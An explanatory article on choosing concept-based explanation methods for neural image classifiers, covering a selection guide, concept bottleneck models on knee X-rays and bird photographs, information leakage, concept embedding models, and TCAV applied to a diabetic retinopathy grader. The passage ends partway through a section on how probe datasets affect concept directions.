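# Choosing a concept-based explanation method for a neural network: model access, concept labels and the explanation wanted

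## Concepts, kinds of explanation and the questions that guide the choice

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in words a person would use, such as "hooked beak" or "green feathers", rather than in terms of pixels or other raw inputs. The approach is part of explainable AI, the field that studies how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most work so far concerns image classifiers, so the example here is a network that names the species of bird in a photograph. Researchers often use bird classifiers too, because the public Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset labels 11,788 photographs of 200 species with more than a hundred visual attributes.

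Such a classifier works in two stages. The backbone, a stack of layers, turns the pixels of a photograph *x* into a long list of numbers called the activations *f(x)*. The final classifier, often a single layer, then turns the activations into an answer *y*, such as "parrot". Training sets the numbers in *f(x)* to whatever values help with the answer, and nobody assigns them a meaning. A concept score *c*, by contrast, measures how strongly one concept is present in the photograph, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, *c* = 0.9 for "hooked beak" indicates a hooked beak with some confidence.

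Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as such a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. Other definitions put more emphasis on human understanding. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, define a concept as a notion that someone can describe in natural language. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that a concept must occur in many examples and bear directly on the task. In practice, these definitions don't always cover the same things, because an algorithm can find a pattern in the activations that satisfies the mathematical definition but that no one has a word for.

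### Concepts and heat maps

The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the answer. Many methods compute this importance as a derivative, which measures how much the score for "parrot" would change if that pixel changed slightly. On a photograph of a parrot, the map may highlight the head. This shows the viewer where the important pixels are, but not whether the shape of the beak, its colour or the ring around the eye affected the score.

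Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point to two further limits. A heat map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know about parrots in general has to look through many maps and generalise by eye. The user also cannot choose a concept to ask about. The researchers then tested how well people read the maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as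 when right. This was a small, artificial test of two heat-map methods, run by the inventors of a competing approach, so it should not carry too much weight on its own.

In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, looked at mock-ups of several kinds of explanation, including heat maps. A common complaint about the heat maps was "It's just highlighting the bird." One participant asked of a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

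The same users liked that concept explanations broke an identification into the parts birders talk about, but they were less happy with the numbers ("is 1.7 good?"). In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. The static concept version, a bar chart with absent concepts struck through, confused 16 of them. Both studies used mock-ups, so they are evidence about how people read a format but cannot show whether a real explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

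### Four kinds of concept

The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025, *ACM Computing Surveys*) distinguishes four kinds of concept. They differ mainly in their source, and therefore in how hard they are to obtain.

A **named concept** (the survey's term is "symbolic") is one that a person defines in advance, such as "beak". Pixels don't include concept names, so someone has to supply concept labels, which record whether the concept is present in each example. Labelling *C* concepts in *N* examples can require *C* × *N* extra judgements, or nearly 1.2 million for one hundred attributes and the CUB photographs. A common shortcut is to label each species once and copy the labels to all its photographs, which reduces the number of judgements to 20,000. However, a photograph of a parrot with its head under its wing is then still labelled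 "hooked beak", even though the beak isn't visible.

A **discovered cluster** ("unsupervised concept basis" in the survey) needs no labels at the start. An algorithm groups examples, or parts of examples, whose activations lie close together. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise a green bird species may contain a cluster of green birds. As Lee and colleagues note, a person must still inspect the clusters and name them, and some may be impossible to name.

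A **prototype** is a stored piece of a training example, such as the hooked beak of one particular parrot, that the network compares with patches of each new photograph. Because the network has to hold the prototypes in its weights, they are available only in a model built to use them.

A **textual concept** is a phrase from a description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". A large language model typically writes the phrases, and a second model, trained on images and text together, scores how well each one fits a photograph. Textual concepts are similar to named concepts, since an ornithologist could have written the same phrase, but in practice no person has checked a textual concept against individual photographs.

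### Three kinds of explanation

Having concepts does not settle what to say with them, and Poeta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation.

A **class-concept relation** describes how important a concept is for an output class. It may be a number, such as +2.7 for "wings", or a logical rule, such as "beak implies parrot". This is the kind of explanation to choose when the question is about the model's answers, such as whether "parrot" depends too much on green plumage.

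A **node-concept association** links a concept to an internal unit of the network. For example, a unit in a late layer might be active when the photograph contains a beak. This association alone doesn't show whether the unit has any effect on the answer "parrot".

A **concept visualization** shows the parts of inputs that express a concept, for example the image patches that best match a stored hooked beak. For a named concept, it looks much like a heat map computed for the concept "beak" instead of the class "parrot". For discovered clusters and prototypes, the user needs the visualization to know what the concept is.

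Many methods give two of these kinds of explanation, and some give all three. Each kind can be local, covering one photograph, or global, covering a whole class or the model's general behaviour.

### Explaining a trained model or building the concepts in

A post-hoc method explains an existing model. It leaves the path from *x* through *f(x)* to *y* unchanged and uses the activations to compute the concept scores *c* outside that path. In an explainable-by-design model (sometimes called "ante-hoc"), the concepts lie on the path, typically in the order *x*, *f(x)*, *c*, *y*, so *y* depends on *c*.

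Post-hoc methods don't change the model, so they don't affect its accuracy, and they are the only option when the model is fixed. Their weakness, according to Poeta and colleagues, is that they cannot guarantee that the model has learned the chosen concepts or uses them. They cite a test on the CUB photographs in which a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of an ordinary network, recovered the concepts with 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained on the concept labels. They read the 91% as a sign that the ordinary network had learned many of the concepts. That is reasonable, but a probe shows only that information about beaks, for example, is present in *f(x)*, and the final classifier may ignore it.

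Built-in concepts let an expert correct a network's concept scores. If "hooked beak" scores 0.1 on an obvious parrot, the expert can set it to 1 and let the network recompute its answer, a step known as an intervention. However, someone has to train or at least alter a model, and the result may be less accurate, depending on the design. Poeta and colleagues list 26 by-design models and, going by the original papers, mark ten as less accurate than an ordinary network, two of them only slightly. Fifteen match the ordinary network or come close, and one has no entry. The guarantee is also limited, because a score named "hooked beak" can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with beaks, a problem known as leakage.

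### The selection guide

Surveys classify concept-based explanation methods in different ways. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) sorts them by whether a concept takes the form of a unit, a vector, a prototype or a tree inside the network, which is useful to someone who designs methods. Poeta and colleagues start from what the user has and wants, and arrange the methods in a decision tree with at most three questions.

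The first question in the tree is whether the user can modify the model. If not, the tree leads to post-hoc methods, and if so, to by-design models. The second question is whether concept labels exist. For post-hoc methods the answer is yes or no, but for by-design models the user may also have a few labels or decide to generate the concepts with another model. The third question depends on the branch, and some branches have no third question. The tree ends in nine categories.

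| Can the user modify the model? | Are there concept labels? | Third question | Category | What its methods do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Which explanation? Class-concept relation | Post-hoc supervised, class-concept | Measure how a named concept bears on an output class |
| No | Yes | Which explanation? Node-concept association | Post-hoc supervised, node-concept | Match internal units with named concepts |
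| No | No | – | Post-hoc unsupervised | Find clusters in the activations and usually estimate their importance for a class |
| Yes | Yes | Labels on the task's own dataset? Yes | Joint training | Train one network on answers and concept labels together |
| Yes | Yes | Labels on the task's own dataset? No | Concept instillation | Train an ordinary network, then build concepts from an outside source into one of its layers |
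| Yes | A few | – | Hybrid | Combine a few named concepts with discovered ones |
| Yes | No | Which unlabelled concepts? Clusters | Unsupervised concept basis | Make the network form its own groups of similar examples during training |
| Yes | No | Which unlabelled concepts? Prototypes | Prototype-based | Make the network compare inputs with stored pieces of training examples |
| Yes | No, but the user will create them | – | Generative | Have a language model write textual concepts and an image-text model score them |

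Most later work builds on or criticizes methods from two of these categories. TCAV, in the first category, measures how sensitive a class score is to changes in the activations along a concept's direction. The concept bottleneck model, in the joint training category, predicts concepts and then predicts its answer from them.

Suppose an ecologist at a conservation charity has a bird classifier from a contractor. She can run it and read its activations, but the contract forbids changing it, so she needs a post-hoc method. The classifier reports far too many parrots, and she suspects that green plumage alone is enough to trigger that answer. Nobody at the charity has annotated anything, but she has only one concept to test, and Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough in one of their tests. She can collect pictures of green birds, plus some random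 photographs for contrast, in an afternoon, which changes her answer about having concept labels from "no" to "yes". She suspects a link between a concept and a class, so she wants a class-concept relation, which is the first row of the table.

If the test confirms the suspicion, the classifier will still report too many parrots, because post-hoc methods don't change the model. Suppose the charity then renegotiates the contract so that it may rebuild the model, and it would like volunteers to be able to correct a wrong concept in the field. The answer to the first question is now "yes". The ecologist's labelled pictures come from outside the training data, which suggests concept instillation. If the charity paid for attribute labels on its own training photographs, joint training would fit, and if it could afford only a handful of attributes, a hybrid model would. With no money for labels,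 she could let a language model write the concepts, or choose prototypes. The interviews with Merlin users give some reason to consider prototypes, since 14 of the 20 picked them as a favourite. But the volunteers would then compare pictures of beaks and have no named score to correct.

Her case also shows that the tree is too coarse. It has only two options for concept labels, having them or lacking them, but the amount of labelling needed ranges from 30 pictures for a single question to over a million judgements for a fully labelled training set. The answer to the second question therefore often depends on the answer to the third.

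The tree is also dated. The survey by Poeta and colleagues came out in 2025 but covers papers only from 2017 to July 2023, and its tree includes generated concepts only for users who can modify the model. However, the survey's short section on newer trends mentions a method that uses the image-text model CLIP to derive a concept's direction in the activations from a written description. With that method, the ecologist might have typed "green feathers" instead of spending an afternoon collecting examples. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, also appear only in that section. They still fit the existing scheme. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, uses the same two divisions, post-hoc or by design and supervised or unsupervised, and treats sparse autoencoders as a common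 way to discover concepts.

A more serious gap is that the tree has a single "no" for both users who can't modify a model and users who can't see inside it. The ecologist could read activations, but a customer who rents a model over the internet often gets only *y* for each *x*. Most of the post-hoc methods in the first three rows need *f(x)*.

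## Knee X-rays and birds: full concept labels and freedom to build the model

Some developers, unlike those who rent a model, control the training and have a concept label for every training image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies two tasks under these conditions: grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays and naming the species in the CUB bird photographs. The paper's concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts the concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

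### Who made the labels

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 images from 4,172 patients. Their model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to four levels from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are signs that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space in a particular part of the knee. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the grade and for joint space narrowing, and a third settled the more important disagreements. One radiologist judged the other signs.

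Even these labels are incomplete, because the radiologists looked for most of the signs only in patients who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. Some concept labels therefore reflect the grade, which makes the grade easier to predict from them.

The bird labels are of lower quality. Online workers with no special knowledge of birds marked 312 attributes, one worker per judgement, and some saw a red belly where others saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise with a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". The team then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 yes-or-no concepts. Many of these describe the same property, since each possible wing colour is a separate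 concept. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) groups the 112 concepts into 28 properties.

After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same list of concepts, but two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

### Three ways to train the model

In a CBM, the concept predictor *g*, which includes the backbone, turns an image *x* into a list of concept scores *ĉ* = *g(x)*, and the label predictor *h* turns those scores into an answer *ŷ* = *h(ĉ)*. To convert an ordinary network, the developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty for wrong concept scores. For the birds, *h* was a single linear layer, so the score for each species was a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores. For the knees, *h* was a small three-layer network.

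In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *h* learns to predict the answer from the human concept labels. The two parts are connected only when the model is in use, so *h* then receives *g*'s predicted scores, which it was not trained on.

Sequential training avoids this mismatch. The developer trains *g* first and then trains *h* on *g*'s scores, so *h* can adapt to the mistakes *g* usually makes.

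Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined loss, summed over the training images:

*L_Y(h(g(x)), y)* + *λ* · Σⱼ *L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)*

The first term penalises a wrong answer, the second penalises a wrong score for each concept *j*, and *λ* sets the balance between them. With *λ* close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not match their names, and with a very large *λ* it behaves like a sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose *λ* = 1 for the knees and *λ* = 0.01 for the birds. Joint training lets the answer influence the concept scores, which helps accuracy but can also lead *g* to encode information in a score beyond the concept it is named after.

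### Accuracy against an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network and a multitask network, which also learns from the concept labels but does not have to base its answer on them. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives more weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Knee grade error (scale 0–3) | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
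|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's and 3.7 points higher than the multitask network's. The comparison with the multitask network is fairer because both models had the same labels.

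The standard network doesn't output concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the concepts from its activations. On the knees, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. These errors are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On the birds, the probes were 91% accurate and the bottleneck models 97%. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so even a probe that always answered "absent" would have high accuracy. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. A developer who knows in advance which concepts matter therefore does better to train the model on them than to probe for them afterwards.

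However, a model can reach 97% without looking at beaks. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can get them right by recognising the species and reproducing its list. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six bottleneck models on synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than chance, although five of the six had concept accuracies of 95–96% on ordinary CUB photographs. They had probably memorised the attributes of each species.

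The concepts did help in a test with misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then reshuffled the scenery for testing. The standard network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and was harder to confuse with any one of them.

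### Correcting a concept by hand

The main reason to accept a bottleneck is that a user can intervene on it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that *h* is linear and uses three signs, each scored from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × hardened bone

For one X-ray, the model predicts 0.5 for narrowing, 2 for bone spurs and 1 for hardened bone, which gives a grade of 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.4. A radiologist sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed and changes 0.5 to 2. The other two scores stay the same, and the grade becomes 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.6. If the true grade is 3, the error falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

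The sequential and joint bird models need an extra step because their label predictors take raw scores as input, and these have no fixed maximum. Koh and colleagues set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

In these experiments, a program made the corrections, rather than a radiologist or birder, by looking up the human label and entering it. On the knee X-rays, two such corrections reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, the program corrected concepts in groups, such as all wing colours together. It had to correct several groups to produce a large gain, partly because it picked them at random.

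The independent models benefited most from corrections, since their label predictors had learned from human labels. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, although without corrections it was slightly worse than the others. A developer who expects users to correct the model often should consider independent training, even though joint training gives better results when nobody intervenes.

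The bird results are probably too optimistic. When the program corrected a visible attribute, it entered the majority label for the species, not what the photograph showed, so each correction also gave the model a reliable clue to the answer. A real user would enter what they see, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that birds of one species can differ with sex and age. Suppose the males of a species are black, the females are brown and most of the photographs show males. A volunteer who correctly reports brown wings on a female then lowers the probability the model assigns to the right species.

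Koh and colleagues also assume that experts identify concepts without mistakes. That is hard to accept, because the people who labelled CUB disagreed with each other. The percentile rule adds to the problem by turning a hesitant "probably red" into a score near the top of the range.

Even accurate corrections can make the answer worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with *λ* = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the penalty was too weak to keep each score matched to the concept it was named after. Corrections also helped less when *h* was linear, for reasons they could not explain. They concluded that task and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well corrections will work. Anyone who plans to rely on corrections needs to test them directly.

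### How information leaks through a concept

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that tells dogs from cats by two concepts, "head" and "tail". Dogs and cats have both, so the human labels are identical for every photograph, and a label predictor given only those labels could do no better than guessing.

But most CBMs pass on probabilities, or "soft" scores. Suppose the concept predictor gives dogs' tails 0.98 and cats' tails 0.90, because dogs' tails are slightly easier to recognise. The label predictor can then learn to predict "dog" whenever "tail" scores above 0.94, and it will always be right. Its explanation will be that the animal is a dog because it has a tail. If a user confirms that a cat has a tail and raises the score from 0.90 to 1, the prediction changes to "dog".

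*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) expresses leakage as a quantity of information:

*I(y; ĉ | c)* = *H(y | c)* − *H(y | ĉ, c)*

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, *c* is the list of yes-or-no concepts and *ĉ* is the list of soft scores. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer and the soft scores leave none, so one bit leaks.

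*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same effect in a real network. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and should have been useless. They trained the concept predictor first, without any information about odd and even. The label predictor still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so leakage does not require joint training. The predicted probability of "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries information about those other digits.

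Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When only one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so a model without leakage can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. A jointly trained model with soft scores reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three were unrelated in the data.

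Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the label predictor on soft scores improves its answers but corrupts the concept predictions and makes interventions less effective. They name an insufficient set of concepts as one cause.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a simple check. The developer takes the concepts whose human labels are least related to the answer, and tests whether the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the labels do.

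Other researchers measure leakage by comparing how much a concept score and its human label each reveal about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used this measure and found a leakage of 0.052 for a standard CBM, averaged over concepts, where zero means no leakage. This result came from a single training run on concepts that an algorithm had discovered. The lowest value in the comparison, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability varied with the classifier used to compute it.

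### Remedies for leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, which turns a soft CBM into a hard one. Alshami and colleagues tested hard models on CUB and two datasets that label the parts of objects. They measured almost no leakage, but the effect on accuracy depended on the concepts available.

| Dataset | Hard CBMs | Soft CBMs | Ordinary network |
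|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 part concepts for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concept labels, and its class accuracy was about 12%. The named parts therefore cannot account for most of the soft models' 71–75% class accuracy, even though these models predicted the parts with 98–99% accuracy. The hard models' 9–10% is close to what the concepts can support.

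This suggests a quick test of the concept set before building a bottleneck model, by training a small classifier on the human concept labels alone. If the classifier does badly, the concept set is too small, and a bottleneck model can reach high accuracy only through leakage. CUB would pass because its majority vote gives each species a fixed list of attributes that almost uniquely identifies it.

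Hard scores don't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* cites their paper as showing that hard scores leak more than soft ones. This is a misreading, because Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the problems they observed to the flexibility of soft scores.

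Several remedies keep the soft scores. One forces the concept scores to be uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict one concept from the unit assigned to another, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. They also tried adding a spare unit to absorb a missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the named ones.

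A side channel, which passes information from the image straight to the label predictor, restores accuracy but makes interventions less effective. Koh and colleagues point out that when a user corrects the "bone spurs" concept, any information about bone spurs that passed through the side channel stays unchanged.

Sun and colleagues replace the label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts belong to each class, and each class's score is the sum of its concept scores. "Head" and "tail" therefore add the same amount to "dog" and "cat" and can no longer separate them. But training marks only concepts on the true class's list as present, so the concept scores may come to reflect the class rather than what is visible in the image.

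### Concept embedding models

The concept embedding model (CEM), introduced in 2022, is meant for cases where a few concepts are not enough for an accurate answer. It represents each concept by a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single score. For "hooked beak", the network computes two vectors from the photograph, *v⁺* for a beak that is hooked and *v⁻* for one that is not, and mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

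*v* = *p* · *v⁺* + (1 − *p*) · *v⁻*

The label predictor reads the mixed vectors of all the concepts. With 22 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it receives 352 numbers instead of 22, so the vectors can also carry a lot of information that no concept covers. If a user confirms the hooked beak, *p* becomes 1 and the label predictor receives *v⁺* for that concept. Because *v⁺* also comes from the photograph, it still carries extra information after the correction. During training, the developer randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with true labels so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

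In tests by Alshami and colleagues, the CEM reached 75% on PartImageNet, four points more than a standard soft CBM and two points less than the ordinary network. On CUB it reached 73%, the same as the ordinary network.

The drawback is that the CEM's concept scores no longer account for the answer. Two photographs can both score 0.9 for "hooked beak" and still send different vectors to the label predictor, and the difference between those vectors has no name. *Measuring What Matters* reports a leakage of 0.098 for the CEM, nearly twice that of the standard CBM. When Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one after another, the CEM's accuracy fell more slowly than any other tested model's, which suggests that it spreads the evidence for an answer across many concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CEMs may be even less interpretable than standard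 CBMs for this reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who also led the work that introduced CEMs, replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing and need not make interventions ineffective. The main experiment used only 22 of the CUB concepts and a model with 500 additional unnamed units. Training included a penalty for wrong answers after all the concepts had been corrected, which teaches the label predictor to use the corrections. This model named the right species 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independent CBM, and predicted the concepts about as well. Its accuracy also rose as more concepts were corrected, whereas the accuracy of some leaky models trained without the penalty hardly changed.

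Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two CBMs trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts similarly to the other model. It is weaker evidence about the 500 unnamed units, which can have small individual weights and still determine the answer together.

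So corrections can still be useful when concepts are missing, provided the training prepares the model for them. A hard bottleneck can also still fully explain why it gave its answer, because it computed the answer from the yes-or-no concepts and nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions, which is true if the explanation has to show why the bird belongs to its species. A volunteer who wants the right species after a few corrections may be better off with the leaky model, while an auditor who has to check the reasons for a diagnosis needs the hard bottleneck and enough concepts to make it accurate.

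## Diabetic retinopathy: explaining a trained grader or replacing it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade each eye 0 (no retinopathy), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, when new blood vessels grow). Neural networks can also assign these grades. A hospital that wants reasons for a network's grades can apply a post-hoc method to the network it already has, or replace that network with a concept bottleneck model. In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) tried both on the same task.

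### The lesions and their labels

The grade depends on the type and amount of damage. Storås and Sundgaard used six lesions as concepts:

- microaneurysms: tiny bulges in small blood vessels
- haemorrhages: bleeding in the retina
- hard exudates: deposits of fat and protein from leaking vessels
- soft exudates: pale patches where the blood supply has failed
- intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA): misshapen small vessels within the retina
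- neovascularization: growth of new vessels

The study combined seven public datasets. Three supplied only a grade for each photograph, three supplied only outlines of the lesions, and FGADR supplied both. The outlines also show whether a lesion is present.

| Dataset | Photographs | Grades | First four lesions | IRMA and new vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Detection | 35,126 | Yes | No | No |
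| APTOS | 3,662 | Yes | No | No |
| Messidor-2 | 1,744 | Yes | No | No |
| FGADR | 1,842 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DDR | 757 | No | Yes | No |
| DIARETDB1 | 89 | No | Yes | No |
| IDRiD | 81 | No | Yes | No |

The ordinary grader was trained on about 33,900 of the 42,374 graded photographs. A bottleneck model with all six concepts could be trained only on FGADR, where only 159 photographs show IRMA and 49 show new vessels.

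### How TCAV works

The post-hoc method was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced. It measures how a class score changes when the activations move towards a concept, so the analyst needs access to the model's activations and gradients.

The analyst first collects photographs with and without microaneurysms, which need not come from the training data. The analyst then runs them through the network, records the activations *f(x)* at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV), *v*, is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the side with microaneurysms.

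Next comes the model's sensitivity to the concept. If *h(f(x))* is the score that the rest of the network computes for grade 2, the sensitivity for a photograph *x* is the directional derivative

*S(x)* = lim (*ε* → 0) [*h(f(x) + εv)* − *h(f(x))*] / *ε* = ∇*h(f(x))* · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* gives the rate at which the grade 2 score changes with each activation. Its dot product with *v*, *S(x)*, is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the direction of the concept. A positive *S(x)* means moving the activations slightly towards "microaneurysms" raises the grade 2 score.

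The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs in a class that have a positive sensitivity. Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV for microaneurysms is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the test data contain five photographs of grade 2 eyes.

| Photograph | Gradient of the grade 2 score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
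| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| E | (3, 0) | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photographs A and B count equally, although the effect on A is ten times as large. A score near 1 therefore means that the concept pushes nearly all the photographs towards the class, though possibly only very slightly.

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different sets of random images as negatives, typically 500, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but they discarded it because it failed this test.

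There is some evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a model does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned pictures, the scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture and on the caption. For cucumbers, the score for the picture and the network's accuracy on pictures without captions both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

### TCAV on the retinopathy grader

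Storås and Sundgaard used 45 positive and 45 negative photographs per concept and repeated the test with 20 negative sets. They balanced the other lesions between positives and negatives, so that a CAV for haemorrhages, for example, would not simply separate damaged eyes from healthy ones. They took the activations from the last block of a DenseNet-121 network and computed the scores on 50 photographs from each grade.

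Lesions can be very small, so they also tried cropping the concept images to the area around the lesions. This hardly changed the scores. But the crops had to be at least 520 pixels on each side, which left some low-resolution photographs almost whole, so the test of cropping was weak.

Most of the scores agreed with the clinical criteria. Microaneurysms should be the only lesion in grade 1, and they had the highest score there. For grade 3, every lesion except new vessels had a high score, as expected. New vessels had the highest score for grade 4, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages.

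The mismatch was in grade 2, where IRMA had the highest score although doctors mainly associate it with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several grade 2 photographs did contain IRMA, and that the grader had also put several grade 3 eyes into grade 2. The score therefore seems to reflect how the grader actually classifies eyes, which makes it more informative than the scores that matched medical criteria. A faithful explanation of a badly trained grader should differ from the textbook, so agreement with the textbook alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

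Kim and colleagues had found a similar clash in another retinopathy grader. One type of aneurysm, typical of grade 2, had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like the model to give this lesion less weight in mild cases.

The high score for new vessels at grade 4 needs more caution. New vessels are a sign of grade 4, so the positive photographs should nearly all be grade 4. Balancing the other lesions leaves the grades unbalanced, so the CAV could partly represent "grade 4 eye" instead of new vessels. It would then score highly for grade 4 whether or not the grader used the vessels.

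### Different probe images, different directions

A CAV is computed from a probe dataset, the labelled examples that the analyst has. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice on the same scene classifier, once from the ADE20k dataset (19,733 images) and once from Pascal (10,103 images).

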